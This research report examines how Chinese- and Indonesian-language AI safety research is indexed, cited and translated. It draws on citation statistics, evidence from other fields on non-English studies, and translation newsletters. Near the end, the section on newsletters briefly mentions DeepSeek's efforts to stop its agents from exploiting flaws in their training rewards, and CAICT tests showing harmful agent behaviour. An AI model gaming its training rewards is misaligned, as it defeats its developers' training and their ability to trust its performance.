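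Language labels have improved more clearly. After the study by Céspedes and colleagues, OpenAlex asked some of them which detection software would work best across hundreds of millions of records. Sainte-Marie (2025) compared the options in *Sorting the Babble in Babel*, and OpenAlex adopted one of the top recommendations. OpenAlex staff then checked a random sample of works whose labels had changed, and OpenAlex reports that the new label was right in the vast majority of cases. But its help pages still define a work's language as the language of its metadata, meaning the title, abstract and other catalogue details. A Chinese article with only an English title and abstract on record can therefore be labelled English, however accurate the software is.

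Many other services build on these records. Leiden University uses OpenAlex for an open edition of its university ranking. Overton, which tracks the research that policy documents cite, uses OpenAlex to identify authors' institutions. The browser extension Unpaywall uses it to find free copies of papers. OpenAlex also offers instructions for AI agents such as Claude and ChatGPT, and a tutorial on finding papers for systematic reviews. A reviewer who searched only OpenAlex would miss most articles in China's core journals. Zheng and colleagues advise anyone looking for work in other languages to check national databases as well.

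ETO also publishes free subject labels that researchers can use to find papers on emerging technologies in OpenAlex. According to ETO, only works with an English title or abstract have labels. An article with only Chinese metadata is therefore unlabelled even if it is in OpenAlex, and a researcher who filters by these labels will not see it.

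## How often this research is cited

The best citation figures for AI safety cover only articles with an English title or abstract, because free databases hold so little of what Chinese-language journals publish. In that group, articles from China rank among the most cited almost as often as American ones. The evidence on articles written in Chinese or Indonesian comes from science in general and suggests that English-language papers rarely cite them.

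### Safety articles by country

For each country, ETO's Research Almanac gives the number of AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, their average number of citations, and how many are "top-cited". ETO's documentation defines a top-cited article as one among the 10% with the most citations from its year of publication. The published shares fit that definition, since they imply about 5,500 top-cited articles out of roughly 56,000. The last column of this table shows the share of each country's articles that are top-cited.

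| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
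| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% |

American articles receive about a third more citations on average than Chinese ones, though almost the same share of each country's articles is top-cited. The difference in averages comes mainly from a small number of famous papers. Top-cited American articles average 235.3 citations, and top-cited Chinese articles average 171.8. In both countries, these articles account for about two-thirds of all citations. Without them, the averages fall to about 18 citations for American articles and 14 for Chinese ones.

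The previous edition of the Almanac, for 2018 to 2023, gives similar results. Its published shares imply that about 15% of both American and Chinese articles were top-cited. But the totals differ a lot between editions. The United States had 30% of all safety articles and 44% of the top-cited ones in the old edition, and has 21% and 30% in the new one. The two periods overlap by five years, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the data. ETO says it has improved its records of authors' institutions. The comparison between countries seems more reliable than any single total.

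A country whose share is above 10% has not necessarily beaten the world average, because some records do not give an author's country and those articles seem to have fewer citations. The ten countries with the most safety articles account for about 57% of all such articles, while the ten with the most top-cited articles account for about 74% of the top-cited group.

### Country or venue

Among safety articles with English titles or abstracts, Chinese ones are not top-cited much less often than American ones, which suggests that readers don't ignore research because it came from China. Tsinghua University has more top-cited safety articles than any other organisation in the Almanac, with 145 of its 588, or about 25%. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has 126 of 646, or about 20%. Tsinghua's articles average 56.5 citations, above the American average. A Chinese group that writes in English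 and posts on arXiv can evidently get plenty of citations.

These figures suggest that venue and language matter more than country, but they do not prove it. The Almanac has no separate figures for arXiv, major conferences and little-read journals. A proper test would compare similar papers from the same university in different venues, and nobody appears to have done this for AI safety.

Writing in English is not enough to make research highly cited. Indian researchers publish almost exclusively in English, according to Pradier and colleagues, but only 4.3% of India's safety articles are top-cited. The cause could be the venues, the subjects, the quality of the work or how well known its authors are. Anakotta's article on superintelligence and terrorism, published in English in an Indonesian law journal, may face the same obstacles.

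India's average is low partly because most of its articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. It published nearly 16 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019. Suppose, as an invented example, that every article gains 10 citations a year, so that an article from 2019 now has 60 and one from 2024 has 10. A country with 100 articles from each of the two years would average 35 citations, while a country with 10 from 2019 and 190 from 2024 would average 12.5. Age matters much less for the top-cited share, because ETO compares each article only with others from the same year, so there must be another explanation for India's 4.3%.

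Joint papers also complicate the comparison, because ETO counts an article by authors in Beijing and Boston once for China and once for the United States. *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that runs ETO, covers AI research in general. It reports that 28% of highly cited American AI papers in 2021, and about 17% of Chinese ones, were joint work between the two countries. Across all fields, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10% of its other papers. The foreign co-authors may have improved the research, or only brought it to the attention of more readers. Some of China's 916 top-cited safety articles could owe their high citation counts to an American co-author.

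Average citation counts are also a poor guide to the typical paper. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI, a subject that ETO's definition of safety includes. The papers had a mean of 93.5 citations but a median of 9, and the three most-cited papers received more than a fifth of all the citations.

China and India had the lowest median citation counts of the countries that Shrestha and colleagues compared. This may partly reflect subject matter. Chinese authors contributed only 1.5% of the work on general methods for fairness, the most-cited subject, but 19% of the work on language models and on recommender systems, where the medians were much lower. The papers came mainly from English-language databases, so the comparison does not cover Chinese-language journals.

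### Who cites Chinese papers

ETO's totals include citations from Chinese authors, so a Chinese safety paper could be among the most cited with few readers abroad. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, which covers AI papers up to 2019, found that Chinese papers in the top 5% by citations received 35% of their citations from outside China. Their foreign citations had risen steadily, but American papers still received more, which CSET attributed to closer ties between the United States and other leading producers of AI research. CSET also found that the United States had a disproportionate share of top papers in subjects including AI ethics and safety.

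Those figures predate most research on language model safety. More recent work on AI as a whole suggests that the two countries still cite each other less than their size would predict. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and the papers that cited them up to 2023. It estimated how many citations each pair of countries would exchange if every country kept its overall totals but otherwise cited at random. From 2000 to 2021, the United States and China exchanged fewer citations than expected, and the shortfall became more pronounced even though the number of citations between them grew. Indonesia's exchange of citations with China strengthened over the same period.

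Gallo and colleagues added citations in both directions together, so their result does not show whether Americans neglect Chinese papers or Chinese researchers neglect American ones. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two directions, using 39 million publications from all fields between 2000 and 2022. Chinese papers had a much stronger tendency to cite American research than American papers had to cite Chinese research, and American papers had almost no such tendency. Other countries had become more inclined to cite Chinese work but still cited it less than expected.

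Both analyses used OpenAlex, which lost most of its supply of Chinese journal articles in the mid-2010s. That gap mainly removes references in Chinese papers, so it is unlikely to explain why American papers cite so little Chinese work. But neither analysis covered AI safety separately, and safety researchers in the two countries might follow each other's work more or less closely than other scientists do.

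Economists and information scientists disagree about whether Chinese authors favour work from their own country. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) examined citations to 3.75 million articles in leading English-language journals. It defined "home bias" as the share of a country's citations that come from home, minus that country's share of the world's publications. By this measure, China had the largest home bias of any major country, and it had grown since 2000. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) used more than 44 million publications from Web of Science. It divided the actual share of home citations by the share found after shuffling citations at random, with each paper's number of references and citations unchanged. By this measure, China's home bias was modest compared with that of other large countries, and shrinking.

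Part of the disagreement comes from whether one subtracts or divides. The table applies both methods to the figures from Qiu and colleagues.

| Country | Citations from home | Share of world publications | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |

China has the largest difference between home citations and share of publications, but India has the largest ratio. The two measures can also move in opposite directions over time. If a country's share of publications rose from 3% to 20% while its home citations rose from 30% to 60%, the difference would grow from 27 to 40 percentage points and the ratio would fall from 10 to 3.

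The uncorrected share of citations from China matters more for judging how far Chinese research reaches other countries. Both teams found that more than half of the citations to Chinese papers come from China. These citations may still be deserved because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a country that leads a field produces much of the best work to cite. Both analyses cover journal articles, whereas most technical safety research appears in preprints and at conferences.

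*Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that in chemistry, American authors cited Chinese articles only half as often as articles from other countries. That figure doesn't account for differences in quality, so fewer foreign citations could simply mean that foreign scientists find Chinese papers less useful. However, Deng and colleagues cite a later article by the same team, which found a gap even after controlling for quality.

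### References to work in other languages

The citation gap between languages is much wider than the gap between countries. Pradier and colleagues examined about 1.5 billion references in papers from 1990 to 2023 and found that 98.89% pointed to works in English. In 2023, 86% of papers were in English. So papers in English cite almost nothing but English work, and papers in other languages also cite a great deal of it.

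Some of this follows from how much English work there is to cite. To allow for that, Pradier and colleagues use a ratio that measures own-language preference, the tendency to cite work in one's own language more often than its share of all publications would predict:

*share of references that are in the paper's own language ÷ that language's share of all publications*

In their example, a language accounts for 10% of publications, but half the references in papers written in that language are to works in the same language. The ratio is 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so these papers cite works in their own language five times as often as its share of publications would predict. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

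More than a quarter of the references in Indonesian-language papers are to other Indonesian-language works, which is more than nine times Indonesian's 2.69% share of publications in 2023. Pradier and colleagues call this an "aggressive preference", but Indonesian authors may have good reasons for it. An article about gaps in Indonesian law, like the one by Putra and Putri, has to draw on Indonesian legal writing.

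A language that accounts for 86% of publications cannot have a ratio above about 1.2, even if its authors cite only work in that language. The English ratio, which is close to 1, is therefore not evidence that English-language authors are open to other languages. The ratio is useful for showing that Indonesian authors form their own readership, but it is a poor measure of how much research is missed by researchers who work in English.

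The 98.89% figure probably exaggerates the dominance of English. Pradier and colleagues had reference lists for only 55 million of their 88 million papers, and the lists were available much more often for papers in English. Wrong language labels in OpenAlex add to the exaggeration. Pradier and colleagues consider the language data for Chinese too poor to support firm conclusions. About 91% of references to books were to books in English, a lower share than for articles and conference papers, so legal and philosophical writing on AI, which relies more on books, may draw on more languages than technical work does.

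The language researchers write in also affects what they cite. *Cross-Lingual Citations in English Papers* (Saier, Färber and Tsereteli, 2021) describes an earlier study of nearly 500,000 papers from 1993 to 2010, which found that Russian scholars devoted 21% of their references to Russian publications when they wrote for Russian-language journals, but only 10% when they wrote in English. If Chinese safety researchers behave the same way, their English preprints will lead foreign readers to few Chinese-language articles.

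### Chinese references in arXiv papers

Saier and colleagues came closest to directly counting citations of Chinese-language works in the papers that AI researchers read, but their count ends in 2019. They searched 39.7 million references in about 1.2 million English-language arXiv papers on physics, mathematics and computer science for notes such as "(in Chinese)". Authors often add such a note after the title of a work in another language, and a program can find it even when a database has no record of the work or its language.

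The search found 2,351 references marked as Chinese, about one in every 17,000, and 23,922 marked as Russian, about ten times as many. About one paper in 66 contained at least one marked reference to a work in another language. These references were about half as common in computer science as in mathematics. Over the years, references to Chinese works became more common and references to Russian works became less common.

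To check the method, Saier and colleagues used software to detect the language of the titles in all the references. They found only ten Chinese titles without a marker. But the check could not detect a Chinese article cited by its English title with no mention of its language. Many Chinese journals print English titles, so the true number of references may be noticeably higher. Such a count could easily miss a citation of the review by Jiang and colleagues if an English-language paper cited it by its English title.

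Authors in English-speaking countries made 41% of the citations to Chinese works, compared with 19% for Japanese and 6% for Korean. Saier and colleagues suggest this may be because Chinese-language research had become more relevant, or because more people at universities in those countries could read it. If the second explanation is right, Chinese-speaking researchers abroad are already introducing some of this research to people who can't read Chinese.

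Authors rarely cited works in other languages, but when they did, they used them for much the same purposes as the English works cited in the same papers. In both groups, about 75% of references provided background and 22% concerned methods. Self-citation did not seem to explain the references to works in other languages.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of citations to AI safety papers in Chinese or Indonesian. The Almanac counts articles by country and does not separate articles in Chinese with English abstracts from those written entirely in English. *Whose fairness?* is the closest study in subject, but the papers it covers come mainly from English-language sources. Saier and colleagues' evidence concerns language, but it covers three whole disciplines and ends before research on large language models grew rapidly.

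Citation counts from existing databases would also be misleading. OpenAlex lacks the reference lists of most Chinese articles, so it could show no citations for a paper that is well known in China. Many Indonesian articles lack DOIs, which makes citations to them hard to match.

To count citations, a researcher could list Chinese-language safety articles from CNKI and Indonesian ones from the national portal Garuda, then search the reference lists of English safety papers for each article's title in both its original language and English. Counts of domestic citations would have to come from Chinese and Indonesian sources. The researcher would also need a comparison group of English papers of the same age, subject and type, because reviews and experiments usually attract different numbers of citations. Even a sample of a hundred articles would show whether the usual number of foreign citations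 was closer to zero or to ten.

### Low citation, value and quality

Citations measure how much attention other authors give a paper. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses them as a sign of influence, not quality, because field size, citation habits, language and existing fame all affect the totals. Language models also tend to favour papers that are already well cited.

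Moskaleva and Akoev (2019), in *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes*, compared papers in several national languages with each country's papers as a whole. The papers in national languages had fewer views and fewer citations, and groups of papers with more views also tended to have more citations. Portuguese and Japanese articles that were free to read received almost twice as many citations as those behind a subscription. These results suggest, but do not prove, that some papers lack citations because few people can find or open them. Better papers may attract more readers and more citations, and better journals may be more likely to offer free access.

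Papers can also be useful to people who never cite them. An engineer in Jakarta might test a bank's chatbot with the Indonesian prompts that Irwandi and colleagues posted, and an official in Beijing might rely on a Chinese review when drafting a standard. Shrestha and colleagues note that citation counts may miss the adoption of methods and benchmarks. For safety research, such uses can matter more than a mention in another paper's introduction.

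Still, some papers have few citations because they are weak or add little. Several of the Indonesian chatbot tests, for example, are small. Many Chinese-language articles review work already available in English, so foreign researchers have little reason to cite them. Papers can also go largely uncited without any language barrier, as India's low share of top-cited articles shows. To separate neglected papers from poor ones, someone has to read them and grade their methods, as reviewers in medicine have done for some studies in other languages.

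## Whether adding it would change the field's conclusions

Nobody appears to have tested whether adding Chinese-language or Indonesian work would change any conclusion in AI safety. Researchers could do this by adding the excluded studies to an existing review and checking whether its answer changed. One suitable review is *The AI risk repository* (2024), a systematic review that gathers published classifications of AI risks into one database. It excluded non-English documents because its team lacked the resources to find and translate them. Another is *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a quicker survey of ways to reduce those risks, which also covered only English documents.

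*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), which reviews alignment work mainly from language-technology research, acknowledges that its English-only rule may have excluded studies shaped by local regulation and culture. It still describes its sample as broadly representative of the field, because the venues it covers publish mainly in English. That reasonably describes one research community, but it doesn't show that studies published elsewhere would have similar findings. Researchers in conservation and medicine have checked this for their own fields, with different results.

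### Conservation: more species and more places

For *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (2021), Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues looked for studies that tested whether conservation measures such as restoring a habitat or relocating animals work. Thirty-eight native speakers of 16 languages went through 326 journals, checking the title and abstract of every paper instead of searching for keywords, so they could find measures nobody had thought to search for.

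Of the 419,679 papers they screened, 1,234 qualified, or about one in 340. An existing database held 4,412 English-language studies that met the same criteria, so the search made the evidence 28% larger. To measure how much ground the studies covered, the team divided the world into squares of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. The English-language studies covered 952 squares. The others covered 353, of which 238 had no English-language study, a gain of 25%. The gains for particular groups of animals varied:

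| Group | Species added | Increase in species covered | Increase in squares covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 9 | 5% | 12% |
| Birds | 217 | 32% | 16% |
| Mammals | 64 | 9% | 12% |

One of the added studies, in Japanese, reports on relocating the endangered Blakiston's fish owl. But studies in 10 of the 16 languages tended to have weaker designs than the English-language ones. Some took measurements only after the conservation work and had nothing to compare them with. Studies in Spanish and Portuguese had designs about as strong as those in English.

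Amano and colleagues measured coverage and did not test whether conclusions changed. The added studies may have agreed with the English-language ones wherever both covered the same species. Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, came closer to testing conclusions by examining meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies into an average effect. They found 40 articles with ecological meta-analyses by at least one researcher at a Japanese institution. Only three of these articles had searched in both English and Japanese and had enough results in each language, and they contained four usable meta-analyses.

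One of the four was about what happens to biodiversity when farmers abandon rice fields. The English-language studies alone showed a gain on average, but all the studies together showed a loss. The Japanese-language studies supplied 47 of the 58 results, including nearly all the results on plants and all those on amphibians and fish, the groups that abandonment affects most. When Konno and colleagues allowed for differences in species or landscape, the gap between languages was no longer significant. Someone who read only the English-language studies could therefore have reached the wrong overall conclusion even if every one of those studies was correct.

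In a second meta-analysis, on how light affects the lifespan of leaves, the English-language studies gave an average effect 7% stronger than all the studies combined. This time, differences in plants, countries and methods did not explain the gap. Konno and colleagues suggest that authors may send weaker results to Japanese journals because they expect international ones to reject them. The other two meta-analyses, both on forestry, showed no significant difference in the main comparison. Four meta-analyses involving one language are a small sample, but they show that leaving out a language can reverse a result.

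### Medicine: few changed conclusions

Researchers in medicine have mostly tested the effect of studies in other languages by removing them from finished reviews rather than adding them. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2020) started with 59 randomly selected reviews, none with a language restriction, from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. The reviews included 2,026 publications, 80 of which were not in English.

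After the team removed the 80 publications, 16 of the reviews lost at least one study. In all, 31 studies dropped out, which affected 40 results. For 38 of these, neither the size of the effect nor its statistical significance changed much. The other two changed in significance, but the review authors told the team they would have drawn the same conclusions with less certainty. No conclusion changed, and the team judged that leaving out publications in other languages could be an acceptable shortcut, especially for rapid reviews. Most of the excluded studies were small, which helps explain why losing them made so little difference.

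The article came out at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A published reply, *Lessons from COVID-19 to future evidence synthesis efforts*, argues that the outbreak showed why reviewers should not ignore work in other languages. Amano and colleagues note that many of the earliest papers on the disease were in Chinese. A random sample of established medical topics would probably not include an emergency whose first evidence came from one country.

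The later *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports* (Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues, 2025) examined 70 reports from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses medical treatments. Almost all of the reports concerned treatments or tests other than drugs. Removing publications in other languages changed the conclusions of four reports, or 6%, and 13 particular findings within them. For 12 of the 13, no usable data remained from which to draw a conclusion.

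The other finding concerned pain after shoulder surgery. Two studies, one published in English and one in German, had tested a machine that moves the patient's joint. Together they were inconclusive, but the English study alone gave a hint that the machine helped. Across the four reports, ten studies made a difference, seven in Chinese and three in German, and the original reports rated all ten as having a high risk of bias. Hausner and colleagues conclude that searching only in English is justified for most topics, with exceptions for treatments available mainly in one region.

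Hausner and colleagues also cite a broader review by Dobrescu and others, in which leaving out studies in other languages changed the statistical significance of 23 out of 259 meta-analyses, or 9%. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for grading medical evidence, notes that the effect appeared greater in complementary and alternative medicine, perhaps because more of that research is in other languages. But even in that field, when Kim, Kong and colleagues (2012) added Korean trials to existing meta-analyses in *Impact of Including Korean Randomized Controlled Trials in Cochrane Reviews of Acupuncture*, only one changed in significance.

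Removing studies from a finished review can only measure the effect of studies that the reviewers had found. *The relationship of publication language, study population, risk of bias* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) examined 84 Cochrane reviews of acupuncture, of which 31 had searched Chinese databases. In those 31 reviews, 54% of the trials were in Chinese, compared with 15% in the others. Removing the Chinese trials from a review that never searched a Chinese database would therefore remove only a small part of the relevant Chinese research. The medical results are reassuring about studies that ordinary searches find, but less so about journals that those searches miss.

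### Why the answers differ

A little algebra explains much of the difference between conservation and medicine. Suppose that every study has equal weight, that a share *w* of all the studies is missing, and that the available studies have an average effect *A* and the missing ones *M*. The true average across all studies is (1 − *w*)*A* + *wM*. Subtracting this from *A* gives the error from using only the available studies:

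*error = w × (A − M)*

Leaving out studies causes little error if few are missing or if the missing ones give similar results. *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, which covers 129 meta-analyses on children's health, found that studies in languages other than English made up 4.4% of those included. If all of these showed no effect, leaving them out would make the average effect too large by 4.4% of its value. In the rice-field meta-analysis, 81% of the results came from Japanese-language studies, so the English-only average was off by about four-fifths of the difference between the English and Japanese results.

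The two groups of studies are more likely to have different results when effects vary by place. Konno and colleagues point out that medical researchers usually study one species under controlled conditions, while ecologists combine results from many species and habitats. A drug may work much the same in Munich and Osaka, but a way of managing farmland can help one species and harm another.

An added study is also more likely to change the conclusion when a question has few others. In the German reports, the findings that changed were largely on questions where studies in other languages were the main or only evidence. A single study could settle a question that had none, but on a question with 200 it would have to be unusually large or different to change the average.

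### Which safety questions depend on place

Relying on English-language studies is more likely to skew the field's conclusions when the evidence depends on place or language, as it does for how a model responds to Indonesian prompts, which incidents occur in Indonesian banks and what Indonesians think about AI. It is less likely to skew conclusions about theorems or training methods. A theorem's truth does not depend on the language of its proof, and a training method should give the same result in Beijing and London if both laboratories use the same model, data and test.

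| Question | Does the answer depend on place or language? | What an overlooked study could add |
|---|---|---|
| Is a theorem about AI control true? | No | A proof or counterexample that nobody else has found |
| Does a training method make a particular model safer? | Little, if the data and tests are the same | A new method, or a repeat that fails |
| How does a model behave in Indonesian? | Yes | Failures that English prompts don't reveal |
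| What harm has AI caused in a country? | Yes | Incidents that English-language news missed |
| What do people and officials want from AI? | Yes | Surveys, laws and official priorities |

A result that holds everywhere can still appear in only one language. Amano and colleagues note that researchers first published the structure of a Nobel Prize-winning malaria drug in Chinese, so people who could not read Chinese had to wait for the information. A Chinese article with a new proof about AI control would be just as valuable to researchers abroad, though its author would probably publish it in English.

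Place probably matters more for tests of model behaviour. If almost all the tests of a model used English prompts, a high average safety score would mainly reflect its behaviour in English. Failures in Indonesian could be missed, much as the English-language studies of rice fields left out amphibians and fish. Repeating the tests from Indonesian journals on a larger scale could show how common such failures are.

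Training results can also depend on language. Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests in English would still have to check whether it refuses them in Javanese. The training method would be the same in every language, but claiming that it works in general would require evidence from more than one.

For incidents and public attitudes, the field may have no evidence at all, rather than a wrong average. A survey in the United States cannot show how much Indonesians trust a bank's chatbot, but one good Indonesian survey could give the first usable answer. The risk rankings from Chinese institutes fill a similar gap for people who study official priorities.

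### The case for leaving weak work out

Adding studies makes a conclusion less reliable if the new ones are badly biased. Vickers and colleagues raised this worry in 1998, when they asked whether some countries publish only positive results. Panagiotou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis (2013), in *Comparative effect sizes in randomised trials*, give Chinese and Russian research on acupuncture as examples of national literatures that contain only significant results. Treatments do not work every time, so a literature without failures suggests that researchers are not publishing them or that the trials are flawed.

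In *and this is why we might as well forget about chinese acupuncture*, Ernst (2014) objects that if every Chinese trial of acupuncture is positive, "one does not need to read the paper", because the reader already knows the result. Ernst cites a review by Chinese scientists to show that not only foreigners find this pattern.

The problem extends beyond acupuncture. *Local Literature Bias in Genetic Epidemiology* (Pan, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2005) compared 161 Chinese studies of 12 links between particular genes and diseases with 309 studies from elsewhere. The Chinese studies were smaller on average, reported stronger links and more often had significant results, according to a commentary, *Selection Bias in Meta-Analyses of Gene-Disease Associations*. But these patterns were more marked in the Chinese studies that appeared in PubMed, the main free database of medical research, than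 in those accessible only in China. A reviewer who relied on PubMed would therefore have seen the more exaggerated part of the Chinese research, and adding the less visible studies might have made the average more accurate.

Trials in some countries can favour a treatment more strongly for reasons other than bias. Panagiotou and colleagues compared trials from more and less developed countries in 139 meta-analyses of deaths. The results differed by more than chance would explain in 11 of them, and in all 11 the trials from less developed countries favoured the treatment more. A treatment may prevent more deaths where more patients would die without it. In trials of steroids given before premature birth, for example, 33% of babies in the untreated groups died in less developed countries, against 16% in more developed ones. Across the 11 topics, trials from the two groups of countries had similar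 risks of bias on the measures the researchers checked.

Li and colleagues tried to separate bias from real differences in acupuncture. Chinese-language trials showed larger benefits than other trials and were much less likely to hide from patients and staff which treatment each patient received. About 97% of them had a high or unclear risk of bias on this point, compared with 51% of the others. In both groups, trials with weaker methods showed larger benefits, and the researchers found no clear evidence that these weaknesses inflated the Chinese-language results more. When they looked only at trials with a low risk of bias, acupuncture still seemed to work better in Chinese patients. These comparisons involved few trials, so they could have missed some difference in bias.

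National patterns can also change. In *Trends and quality of randomized controlled trials on acupuncture conducted in Japan*, Masuyama and Yamashita (2023) looked at trials comparing acupuncture with sham treatment, conventional treatment or no treatment. Acupuncture did better in none of the three comparisons from the 1990s, 80% of those from the 2000s and 69% of those from the 2010s. Three-quarters of the trials they reviewed were in Japanese, so excluding work in Japanese would have removed negative results as well as weak trials.

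Other objections apply more directly to AI safety. Paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to academics who need publications, could add false results to the evidence. There seems to be no estimate of how common such papers are in this field. Many regional articles also repeat arguments from English-language work. A reviewer who treated ten articles repeating the same argument as independent support would be counting that argument ten times.

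Political limits on publication are harder to deal with. Chinese academics cannot freely publish some kinds of criticism of the state, so a review of their articles might make them seem more content with government uses of AI than they are. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reviews the concerns and preferred solutions in Chinese academic writing on AI ethics. Such a review is good evidence of what scholars say in print, but their silence on a subject does not show that they are unconcerned about it.

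Reviewers can address most of these objections by judging each study by stated criteria instead of rejecting a whole country or language, which research on quality does not support. According to *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies*, some comparisons found better methods or reporting in English-language studies, and others found no significant difference. Amano and colleagues recommend giving studies different weights according to their quality and their relevance to the decision at hand. They warn that discarding every weak study could delay or mislead decisions where better evidence doesn't exist.

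Suitable criteria for a test of a language model might include:

- Did the researchers name the exact model and version?
- Did they publish their prompts and scoring rules?
- Did two people score the answers independently?
- Did the test compare the same requests in more than one language?

A reviewer who applied these criteria to the Indonesian test by Irwandi and colleagues might reuse its prompts but give its scores little weight. Reviewers could trace each repeated claim to its original study and count it once.

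Criteria cannot recover studies that censorship or fear kept out of print, so a reviewer would have to look for other evidence, such as interviews or writing by Chinese scholars abroad. Grading also takes time. In the conservation search, people screened about 340 papers for each useful one, and they could recognise a relevant study more easily than someone who has to work out whether 安全 means "safety" or "security" in each Chinese article.

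### Peer reviewers and the language a paper studies

A paper written in English can still be at a disadvantage because of the language it studies. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) examined 15,645 peer reviews of 7,906 papers from recent language-technology conferences, looking for comments that judged a paper by the language it studied instead of its scientific merit. The language studied is that of the data or speech, whatever language the paper is written in, so a paper in English about Korean grammar would count as a paper on Korean.

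*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed research on software that analyses students' comments about teaching. It searched only in English, but of the 195 studies whose data it could assign to a language, just 45.6% used English data, and 22.1% used Chinese. A safety researcher who reads only English can therefore still find some tests in other languages, provided the tests were written up in English.

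To identify biased comments, Barkhordar and colleagues first had experts label 529 passages from reviews, with access to the papers for context. A request to test a method in English could be fair if its authors claimed it worked in every language, but unfair if they had studied only Korean and made no wider claim. The team then tried six language models on the same passages and used the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the full collection.

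| Language or languages studied | Reviews | Reviews with a biased comment |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.37% |
| One language other than English | 676 | 14.79% |
| Chinese only (included in the row above) | 352 | 10.5% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% |

Reviews of papers on a single language other than English were biased about 40 times as often as reviews of papers on English. Some of this bias was positive, such as praise for choosing a neglected language with no discussion of the methods, but negative bias was more common, appearing in 71 reviews compared with 31 for positive bias. Reviews of papers involving Indonesian showed a noticeable amount of positive bias, though the sample was small.

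In 62% of the passages that experts had labelled as negatively biased, reviewers demanded that a method work in more languages than the authors had claimed. In another 16%, they dismissed a paper's importance, for example because few people would benefit. In the rest, they questioned the choice of language or treated English as the standard the results had to meet. Reviewers would rarely make these last two complaints about a paper on English, so the 40-fold gap partly reflects the kinds of bias the team counted. But they could demand more languages of any paper, and they did so far more often when the paper covered a single language other than English.

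A researcher who tests a model's safety in Indonesian might therefore face objections at a major conference that someone testing it in English would not. If that leads the researcher to choose a regional journal, findings that depend on the language tested would be especially likely to end up where few safety researchers look. The study cannot show how often this happens, because its data came mostly from accepted papers and it did not cover AI safety separately.

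## Translation by people and by machines

A few small teams regularly translate Chinese writing on AI or summarise it in English. They mostly pick policy documents, standards and company news, so a ministry's white paper is much more likely to reach English readers than a journal article.

### Newsletters and translation projects

Concordia AI writes its newsletter in English and summarises Chinese documents instead of translating them in full. It published four regular briefs between September 10 and October 29, 2026, one every two or three weeks. Their main stories were about regulators, a new safety framework, talks with the United States and export controls. The newsletter also covers companies' work, such as DeepSeek's attempts to stop its agents from exploiting flaws in their training rewards. None of the headlines from May to October refers to an article in a Chinese-language journal.

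Jeffrey Ding translates whole documents for the *ChinAI Newsletter*. Ding told a McKinsey podcast some years ago that each week's choice was usually an article, government white paper or blog post that Ding had enjoyed reading. The newsletter's archive lists 12 issues between March 9 and early June 2026, almost one a week.

Readers now help choose what ChinAI translates. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding previewed ten recent articles and asked readers to vote for the next full translation, giving extra weight to paying subscribers. Most of the articles came from technology and business media, and none came from a technical journal. One presented new CAICT safety tests of AI agents, which showed high rates of some harmful behaviour. Two readers voted in the comments and neither chose the safety tests, though others could vote by email. In another vote, readers overwhelmingly chose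 the CAICT governance report that ChinAI translated, although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI.

CSET, the Georgetown University centre, translates official and think-tank documents in full. Its *Translation Snapshot* (2023) lists seven white papers on the AI industry, and its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) lists five standards and related documents on generative AI. None of the 12 is a journal article, though the full catalogue may contain some, since each list is a selection on one theme. CSET also takes requests, so a safety researcher who found a promising Chinese article could ask for a translation.

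The delay between the Chinese publication of these 12 documents and CSET's translation varied widely, with a median of about six and a half months.

| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated by CSET | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI services | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 5 weeks |
| White paper on trustworthy AI | July 9, 2021 | August 25, 2021 | 7 weeks |
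| White paper on AI security standards | November 1, 2019 | May 14, 2020 | 6 months |
| Draft standard on training data for generative AI | April 3, 2024 | November 7, 2025 | 19 months |
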